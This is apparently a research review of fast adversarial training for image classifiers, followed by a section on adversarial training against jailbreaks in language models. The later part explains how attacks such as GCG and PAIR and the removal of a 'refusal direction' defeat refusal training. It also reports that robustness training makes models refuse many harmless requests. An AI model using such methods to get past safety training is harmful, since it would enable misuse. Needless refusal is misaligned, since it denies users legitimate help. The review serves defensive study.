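*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, an earlier study of the same collapse, shows that the weights can return to a robust state. It tested networks every ten batches during FGSM-RS training. Even a network that looked robust at the end of every epoch lost most of its robustness for a few batches and then regained it. In longer training, recovery eventually failed, and all 25 runs with a schedule meant for 100 epochs collapsed before epoch 70.

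The paper proposes that once the gradient at the image has become misleading, the random start usually still finds a useful attack direction, but less often as training goes on. To test this, the researchers removed the random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever robust accuracy on held-out images dropped. Plain FGSM training then stayed robust overall, despite several brief collapses. A network tested right after recovering from one of these collapses had 40.2% accuracy under PGD-10 and 38.7% under FAB, so it hadn't just learned to resist PGD.

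This narrows Pan's claim. Training on the one-step loss may not move the weights towards robust ones, but training on the PGD loss does, and about 20 batches can be enough. The collapsed weights must therefore be close to robust ones, in the sense that a few updates with a working attack can move them there.

The paper's final results also show how much of the path one-step training can cover. All networks here are the same small ResNet, tested on CIFAR-10 with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts:

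| Training method | Robust accuracy (%) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS, 30 epochs | 46.1 | 12 |
| FGSM-RS with PGD when needed | 48.4 | 28 |
| The same, then PGD from epoch 70 | 53.1 | 41 |
| PGD throughout | 51.7 | 166 |

After one-step training, fewer than ten epochs of PGD were enough to match training with PGD throughout. This is good evidence that one-step training brings the weights close to ones that give strong robustness. It also suggests that a precise attack matters mostly late in training, when the network already resists weaker attacks.

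### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's own remedy doesn't require PGD training. After each epoch, it compares PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images with the best value so far. If accuracy has fallen by more than 8 points, it replaces the current weights with their running average. In 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell by more than 6.5 points, while in the first abnormal epoch of every observed collapse it fell by at least 9.6.

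The rule is added to a new one-step method that trains on clean images and applies two penalties to differences between the network's scores for clean and attacked images. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the best existing fast methods and about two hours for PGD. Over four seeds, the combination reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.20 and no collapse. Averaged PGD reached 50.49%.

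Without resets, two of the four seeds collapsed and ended below 8%. This is limited evidence for resetting, because the rule was triggered in only one of the four protected runs. The other seed that had collapsed before survived without a reset, probably by chance. Pan notes that adding measurements to a run changes its random numbers and therefore which seeds collapse. The rule also couldn't have detected the original collapse of the seed that survived without a reset, because PGD-10 accuracy on the held-back images stayed high.

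Tests on the one seed that needed resetting are more convincing:

- Resetting at a fixed epoch, without checking for a collapse, gave 49.99%.
- Raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch, and the run ended at 7.94%.
- Responding to the drop by changing the loss, without resetting the weights, gave 7.05%.

So the reset itself can rescue a run if it comes early enough. Four runs without a collapse are too few to show how often it works, since they are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 53%. The rule played no part in the main results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, so those results are due to the new training loss.

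Resetting fails for plain FGSM training. The best version ended at 38.3%, about the same as the benchmark result from choosing a good averaged checkpoint, and a version without a limit reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs. Pan attributes this to a steady bias in the drift, which also shifts the average.

This explanation leaves a gap. Pan measured the flat path in plain FGSM training, but the claim that drift averages out assumes no steady bias, and Pan accepts that plain FGSM has one. A full test would repeat the checkpoint measurements on the new method, where the assumption is supposed to hold. Brief PGD training did rescue plain FGSM, so a working attack seems to matter most when a network is collapsing.

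The damage isn't limited to a small part of the weights either. Pan restored the layers that had changed most, up to a fifth of the total, to their values from before the collapse. PGD-10 accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network. Removing one channel had allowed He and colleagues to train a collapsed network again, but that network needed further training to become robust.

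### How much does averaging add?

In the benchmark, weight averaging raises the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny-ImageNet. There is no such comparison for a fast method, so we can only estimate how much fast methods gain from averaging.

In Pan's FGSM run, the averaged weights were at most about two points better than the current ones just before the collapse. Averaging helped there mainly by preserving a network that training was about to ruin. Before averaging became common, de Jorge and colleagues found that N-FGSM trailed ten-step PGD by 3.2 points. In the benchmark, where both methods use averaging, it trails by 1.1 points under PGD-50. The training recipes differ in other ways too, but averaging probably accounts for no more than a couple of points of the fast methods' progress relative to PGD.

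Weight averaging can't explain why one-step training works, because Wong, Rice and Kolter reached 46% robust accuracy with FGSM-RS without it. Adding it makes both fast and slow methods more robust, but it also makes the fast ones look more stable than they are.

Weight averaging also does not reliably prevent collapse. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) reports that FGSM-RS with ordinary averaging still collapsed and gained little robustness. Late in those runs, nearly all the weights added to the average came from a model that had already collapsed. A selective version that reduced the influence of these weights prevented the collapse and improved results under every attack tested. As with Pan's reset, averaging helps only while most of the averaged weights are robust.

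### Flat minima and weight perturbation

Averaged weights tend to lie in flatter parts of the loss surface, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Researchers have long suspected that such flat minima generalise better to new data. In 2020, Wu and colleagues extended this idea to adversarial training in *Revisiting Loss Landscape for Adversarial Robustness*. They found that the flatter the adversarial loss is in the weights, the smaller the gap between robustness on training images and on new ones.

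Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) perturbs the weights as well as the images. For each batch, it finds a small change to the weights that raises the adversarial loss, computes the update at the changed weights, and then removes the change. This makes the adversarial loss flatter and improves several kinds of adversarial training.

Stutz measured flatness using both random changes to the weights and the worst changes an attack could find, with measures that don't depend on the scale of the weights. Flatness fell during robust overfitting, so stopping early selects a flatter network. AWP, TRADES, extra unlabelled images, weight decay and even deliberately wrong labels all led to flatter and more robust networks. The correlation is convincing because it holds across so many methods, but these methods could easily affect flatness and robustness separately.

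Random noise in the weights has a similar effect. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion*, added penalties to TRADES that approximate its average loss under small Gaussian changes to the weights. Robustness and clean accuracy both improved. Their plots show that the loss also became flatter with respect to changes in the image, although the method adds noise only to the weights.

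Most of this work is about generalisation in multi-step training. Catastrophic overfitting is a different problem, because a collapsed network has lost its robustness on its training images too. In Pan's interpolation, the one-step loss was nearly flat along the path to collapse while accuracy under PGD fell steeply, so a method that flattened only the one-step loss might do nothing to prevent the collapse.

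### Why adversarial training has a rougher weight landscape

Adversarial training is harder to optimise than ordinary training because the worst perturbation changes along with the weights. In 2020, Liu and colleagues bounded how much the gradient of the adversarial loss L_ε can change between two sets of weights:

‖∇L_ε(θ₁) − ∇L_ε(θ₂)‖ ≤ C‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εK

C and K limit how fast the gradient with respect to the weights changes as the weights and the image change, respectively. The term 2εK doesn't shrink as the two sets of weights approach each other, so Liu and colleagues concluded that the adversarial loss isn't smooth.

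Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, point out that this doesn't follow, because the bound leaves out how the perturbation depends on the weights. If the worst perturbation changes gradually with the weights, the loss is still smooth. They worked this out for a binary linear classifier. Under an l2 budget, the worst perturbation turns gradually as the weights change, and the loss is smooth except where all the weights are zero. Under an l∞ budget, the perturbation of each pixel depends only on the sign of its weight. If a weight changes from 0.001 to −0.001, the perturbation of that pixel jumps by 2ε.

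They also found that flattening the loss in the inputs can make it rougher in the weights. Take a network with one weight θ and one input x, and let the loss be

L = θx − ½hx²

The worst input is x = θ/h, as long as this lies within the budget. The loss there is θ²/(2h), and its curvature in θ is 1/h. If the input curvature h falls from 1 to 0.1, the weight curvature of the adversarial loss rises from 1 to 10.

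As h shrinks further, the worst input soon reaches the edge of the budget and stays there, which ends this trade-off. The loss is then linear in θ except for a sharp bend at θ = 0, where the attack switches sides. Fast adversarial training relies on a nearly linear loss, so it should mostly be in this situation, with few problems until the signs of the gradient start to change.

Kanai and colleagues used EntropySGD to smooth out the remaining bends. The method averages over nearby weights, favouring those with low loss. It sped up adversarial training and improved robust accuracy.

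### Robustness from sharpness-aware minimisation alone

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) can test whether flat minima alone make networks robust, because it seeks flat minima while training only on clean images. It uses one gradient step to estimate the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights, then minimises that loss. FGSM training does much the same with pixels instead of weights. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) reported in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* that SAM makes networks more robust without lowering clean accuracy.

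The same researchers and others ran larger tests a year later. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, got these results on CIFAR-100, using AutoAttack with an l2 budget of 32/255:

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SGD) | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 77.8 | 30.1 |
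| Adversarial, l∞ budget of 1/255 | 72.1 | 58.6 |
| Adversarial, l∞ budget of 8/255 | 58.3 | 52.4 |

SAM more than doubled robust accuracy and slightly improved clean accuracy. But an l2 budget of 32/255 is tiny. Spread evenly over the image, it changes each pixel by about half a brightness level. The usual l∞ budget allows perturbations 14 times as long in l2 norm. Adversarial training with a small budget also has a much better tradeoff, since it gains 33 points of robust accuracy over SAM with ρ = 0.4 and loses less than seven points of clean accuracy.

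Zhang and colleagues think SAM makes a network rely more on robust features. They support this with a linear model that has one robust feature and many weak ones, where η is the average strength of a weak feature. Adversarial training multiplies the relative weight on the robust feature by η/(η − ε), while SAM multiplies it by about 1 + ⅔ε², where ε is now the size of the weight change. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, adversarial training doubles the relative weight and SAM raises it by less than 0.2%, so SAM's effect in this model is in the right direction but very small.

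More recent evidence suggests a different mechanism. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* separates adversarial examples that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit one network's blind spots. It runs the clean and attacked versions of each image through four other networks, trained the same way from different seeds. If their combined output barely changes between the two versions, the example is probably a bug.

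SAM protected mainly against these bugs and not against changes to predictive features, while adversarial training protected against both. Weak attacks on ordinary networks relied on bugs in a sizeable share of cases, but stronger ones mostly changed the features. This would explain why SAM helps at tiny budgets, and it gives little reason to expect it to help much at 8/255.

### Are flatness in the weights and in the inputs linked?

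The two kinds of flatness are linked only over short distances. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) derived the link for a network's last layer in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*. This layer multiplies its weights w by the features φ(x) that the earlier layers compute, so a small change to the features affects the scores in the same way as some small change to w. If the loss is flat in w, it therefore also rises slowly as the features change.

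For a perturbation of l2 length δ, the leading term of their bound on the rise in loss is

(δ²L²/2r²) · κ, with κ = ‖w‖² · ‖φ‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

Here κ measures sharpness in the last-layer weights, pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j, and r is the smallest length of the feature list. L is an upper limit on how fast the features can change as the image changes. Flat weights therefore don't help much if the earlier layers greatly amplify small changes to the image. The bound assumes that training has reached a minimum, and Walter and colleagues don't intend it as a practical guarantee.

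The factor pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) creates a bigger problem because, as with input curvature, confidence alone can make a network look flat. Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct one a probability of 0.9. Multiplying w by five increases ‖w‖² 25-fold, but it also pushes the probability so close to 1 that κ falls about 200-fold. The network is now much flatter but no more robust, because it makes the same decision as before on every image, clean or attacked.

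Walter and colleagues used this kind of rescaling in their experiments. As they increased the scale, the loss stayed flat farther along the path of a weak attack before rising abruptly. The flatness kept the loss low near the image but did not prevent the attack from changing the network's answer.

They also tracked sharpness during a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255 on an ordinary network. Sharpness rose as the image approached the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss stayed high. The attack had reached a large, flat region where the network misclassified the image with high confidence.

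## Do the explanations hold for language models?

Language models take text as input instead of pixels, and a word can't be changed by a small amount such as 8/255. A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. An attacker who can only type has to choose among whole tokens, but a trainer can change the embeddings gradually by following a gradient, as with pixels. Adversarial training that uses little compute therefore perturbs a language model's embeddings, or the activations of later layers, instead of searching for words.

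The aim is also different. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer one anyway. Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that an attack gets the model to answer. A model that refuses everything would score a perfect 0%, so they also count how many harmless requests it answers.

Three separate claims need testing: that training changes one internal feature, that robustness to embedding changes carries over to real text attacks, and that training smooths the loss around a prompt.

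### Gradient steps in place of a word search

R2D2, an earlier method, trains a model on real text attacks. It uses GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens to add to the request and runs the model on hundreds of candidates at every step. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced this search with an attack on the embeddings. Their method, CAT (continuous adversarial training), works as follows:

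1. Take a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ.
2. Use ten gradient steps to find a change δ to the embeddings that makes ŷ more likely, keeping the change to each token within a small l2 budget.
3. Update the weights so that y becomes more likely and ŷ less likely at x + δ.
4. Train on ordinary conversations as well, to keep the model useful.

Apart from the weight given to each term, the loss is

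−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y′ | x′)

where x′ and y′ are an ordinary question and its answer. If forward and backward passes count separately, one adversarial example takes 20 passes with CAT and 2,570 with R2D2.

The embedding perturbations improve robustness beyond what the extra training on refusals achieves. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small model, with a variant called CAPO that doesn't need ordinary conversations as training data. The success rate of the GCG attack fell from 70% to 17.5%. Without the perturbations, the same training lowered it by only 2.5 points.

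CAT needs little compute because it replaces the search over words with gradient steps. But it takes as many of these steps as PGD-10, so it wouldn't count as fast adversarial training by the standards of image classifiers. Most results for language models therefore provide little evidence about whether one step is enough.

In one exception, Xhonneux and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B with a single step equal in size to the budget, and GCG's success rate fell to 7.5%. The test used 40 requests, so GCG succeeded on three, compared with seven for the ten-step version. That difference is too small to rank the two. They tested the one-step model only with GCG, which uses gradients, so gradient masking could have weakened the attack. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that one-step training is safe from collapse.

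### Attacks on the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations inside the model. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue that later layers represent text more abstractly, so perturbing them can trigger a failure even if no one has found a prompt that would cause it. They perturbed a single layer to raise the ordinary training loss and didn't test jailbreaks.

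In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) aimed the perturbations at specific harmful answers. They attacked four layers at once and combined this with embedding attacks. After this training, GCG succeeded against Llama-3-8B 0.9% of the time, compared with 3.9% after ordinary refusal training. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 3.3% of the time, compared with 14.3%. The training took nine times as many passes as refusal training, whereas R2D2 took over 6,500 times as many.

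### Does training change one internal feature?

A model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, and much of the difference lies along one direction. To find this refusal direction, researchers subtract the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. If r is this direction, scaled to length 1, they can remove it from an activation h by computing

h − (r · h) r

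Removing it makes many models answer requests they would otherwise refuse.

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, found that four quite different jailbreak methods all shift activations away from the refusal direction. When the researchers restored the activations along this direction to their usual level for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. This is good causal evidence that these attacks work by suppressing activation along the refusal direction.

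The training method ReFAT removes the refusal direction while the model learns to refuse. It recomputes the direction every four training steps, which takes only a few extra forward passes, and it doesn't need to search for a perturbation. These are the results for Llama-3-8B. The last column gives forward and backward passes relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

| Training method | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) | Success with direction removed (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | Passes |
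|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 | 97.2 | – |
| Refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 96.4 | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 43.9 | 90.2 | 2,566 / 6 |
| CAT | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 | 96.6 | 11 / 11 |
| LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 | 98.0 | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 97.6 | 1.5 / 1 |

ReFAT makes refusal less dependent on this direction. GCG succeeds least often against LAT, but removing the direction still succeeds against it 45% of the time. A model can therefore become more robust to a text attack while its refusals still depend heavily on that direction.

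Yu and colleagues also claim that removing the direction approximates the worst possible perturbation, but their evidence for this is weaker. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions of the same length and found that it did nearly the most damage when taken from the last few layers. As the calculation for pixels showed, random directions are very poor attacks in high dimensions, so doing more damage than most of them doesn't show that a perturbation is close to the worst case.

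*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) measured how training changes the refusal feature in Llama-2-7B. In the original model, the two main directions accounted for 54% of the variation in how activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts. The figure was 49% after embedding-space training and about 74% after latent adversarial training (LAT). LAT concentrated the feature instead of spreading it out, which Abbas and colleagues hadn't expected.

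They then removed each model's own refusal direction. The embedding-trained model still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 20% for the original and 17% for LAT. The gap between the last two is too small to rank those models. Yu and colleagues also found that embedding-space training resisted this attack better than LAT, although the two papers used different versions of LAT.

Training changes the refusal feature, but not always in the same way. The later *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) also trains a model to refuse while its refusal features are masked.

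### Does the robustness carry over to real text?

Embedding attacks produce lists of numbers that usually match no token, so it isn't obvious that training on them should help against text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under the text attack GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation comes from only four models, and all of them are versions of Gemma-2B. The drop in GCG's success across several model families is better evidence that the training helps.

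The robustness carries over much less well to rewording. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) tests models with seven kinds of prompt, from direct requests to automated attacks, and counts a request as broken if any of them succeeds. The method of the same name rewords some of the harmful requests before perturbing their embeddings. These are results for Llama-3-8B on 40 requests:

| Training method | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) | Any attack succeeds (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
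|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 67.5 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| CAT | 7.5 | 70.0 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| LAT, released model | 0.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 63.6 |
| MixAT | 22.5 | 2.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| MixAT with some GCG examples | 2.5 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 47.6 |

CAT greatly reduced GCG's success but did nothing against PAIR. Across four models, at least one attack succeeded on 67.5% to 92.5% of requests after CAT, and on 7.5% to 25% after MixAT. Training Zephyr-7B with MixAT, which uses reworded requests, cost about $11, compared with $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2. Adding GCG examples raised MixAT's cost to $80.

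Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) showed in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that MixAT also had a serious weakness. They used another language model to write natural-looking prompts to fit a given harmful answer. On Llama-3-8B, this attack succeeded 88% of the time against CAT, 94% against LAT and 77% against MixAT with GCG examples.

Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods search thoroughly around each training prompt but use too few prompts. Their method, DAT, generates many more prompts and applies CAT's embedding attack to each. After this training, at least one attack succeeded on 36% of requests for Llama-3-8B and 18% for Qwen2.5-14B. This evaluation favours DAT because its training prompts come from the same kind of generator as the strongest attack.

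Their ablation is more informative. Training on the generated prompts without embedding attacks cut the new attack's success rate to 23%, but an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt still succeeded 88% of the time. Adding embedding attacks to the training reduced that 88% to zero. Training with embedding attacks therefore does protect against some text attacks, and training on varied prompts protects against others.

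Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, tried to prove why the robustness carries over. They study a simplified transformer whose attention is linear. It sees N worked examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one, while an attacker changes the last M examples by up to ρ each. After training with an embedding budget of ε, the expected error under attack is at most

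O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which describe how much it stretches inputs in different directions. For fixed singular values, a larger ε lowers the first term. But training also changes the singular values, and they may depend on ε, so the bound may not fall. The proof also assumes continuous inputs, so it doesn't cover replacing one token with another, which is the hard part of the question.

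Fu and Wang also added a penalty that keeps the singular values close together. With Vicuna-7B, a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older model 65% of the time, up from 37% with CAT, but robustness was slightly worse. This isn't strong support for the theory, because they also reduced the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which could explain the improvement, and changing the strength of the penalty made little consistent difference.

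### The cost in needless refusals

The usual test for needless refusals is XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Dékány and colleagues found that CAT and MixAT both made Llama-3-8B refuse more than half of these requests. Qwen2.5-32B answered 98.8% of them before adversarial training, 42.0% after CAT and 47.2% after MixAT. If these figures are typical, much of the robustness comes with a tendency to refuse requests that merely look risky.

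Yu and colleagues found almost no such drawback. Their training data for ReFAT included 150 XSTest examples, which probably improved its result but can't explain the result for LAT. For LAT, they tested the Llama-3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, and it answered 98.0% of harmless requests. Dékány and colleagues measured 63.6% for what appears to be the same model.

Hu and colleagues give the original Llama-3-8B a score of 66.0%, compared with 97% to 98% in the other two papers, so the scoring must differ. In their tests, CAT and DAT both lowered the score to 46.4%. A drop appears in two of the three papers, but its size is uncertain.

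Models trained on text attacks also refuse harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 simple requests in the same style as the harmful ones, such as asking for a story, and the R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of them. Most of their own models answered at least 90%, though one answered 65%. When they put 5,700 exam questions to Zephyr-7B as chat messages, it refused none before adversarial training, 217 after embedding-space training and 308 after R2D2 training.

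Adversarial training can have drawbacks besides refusals. In Fu and Wang's experiments, CAT reduced GCG's success rate on Mistral-7B from 74.6% to 7.4%, but the judge's preference for the model's answers fell from 91% to 16%.

### Does training smooth the loss around a prompt?

The idea that smoothness helps language models is older than this work on jailbreaks. SMART and FreeLB, two methods for fine-tuning models such as BERT, add adversarial noise to the embeddings. As Xhonneux and colleagues describe them, SMART promotes smoothness in the embedding space, and FreeLB trains the model to give the same output despite the noise. Both aim to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not robustness to attack.

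*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan et al., 2020) reports similar benefits without an attack. Its method, R3F, adds random noise to the embeddings and penalises the resulting change in the model's output. R3F took less computation than SMART and FreeLB and gave better results on language understanding and summarisation tasks. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) describes R3F as favouring a locally smooth prediction function. The noise therefore doesn't seem to have to be adversarial to improve ordinary accuracy.

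That doesn't carry over to robustness, for which random noise is a much weaker training signal. Casper and colleagues compared LAT with random perturbations of the same size. On images, LAT gave a better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness throughout. On a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, LAT did better where clean accuracy and robustness were both fairly high, but not everywhere. The text experiment used human-written adversarial examples, not jailbreaks of a chat model.

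None of these papers measures input curvature or local linearity around a prompt, so they provide no direct evidence that adversarial training smooths the loss of current language models.
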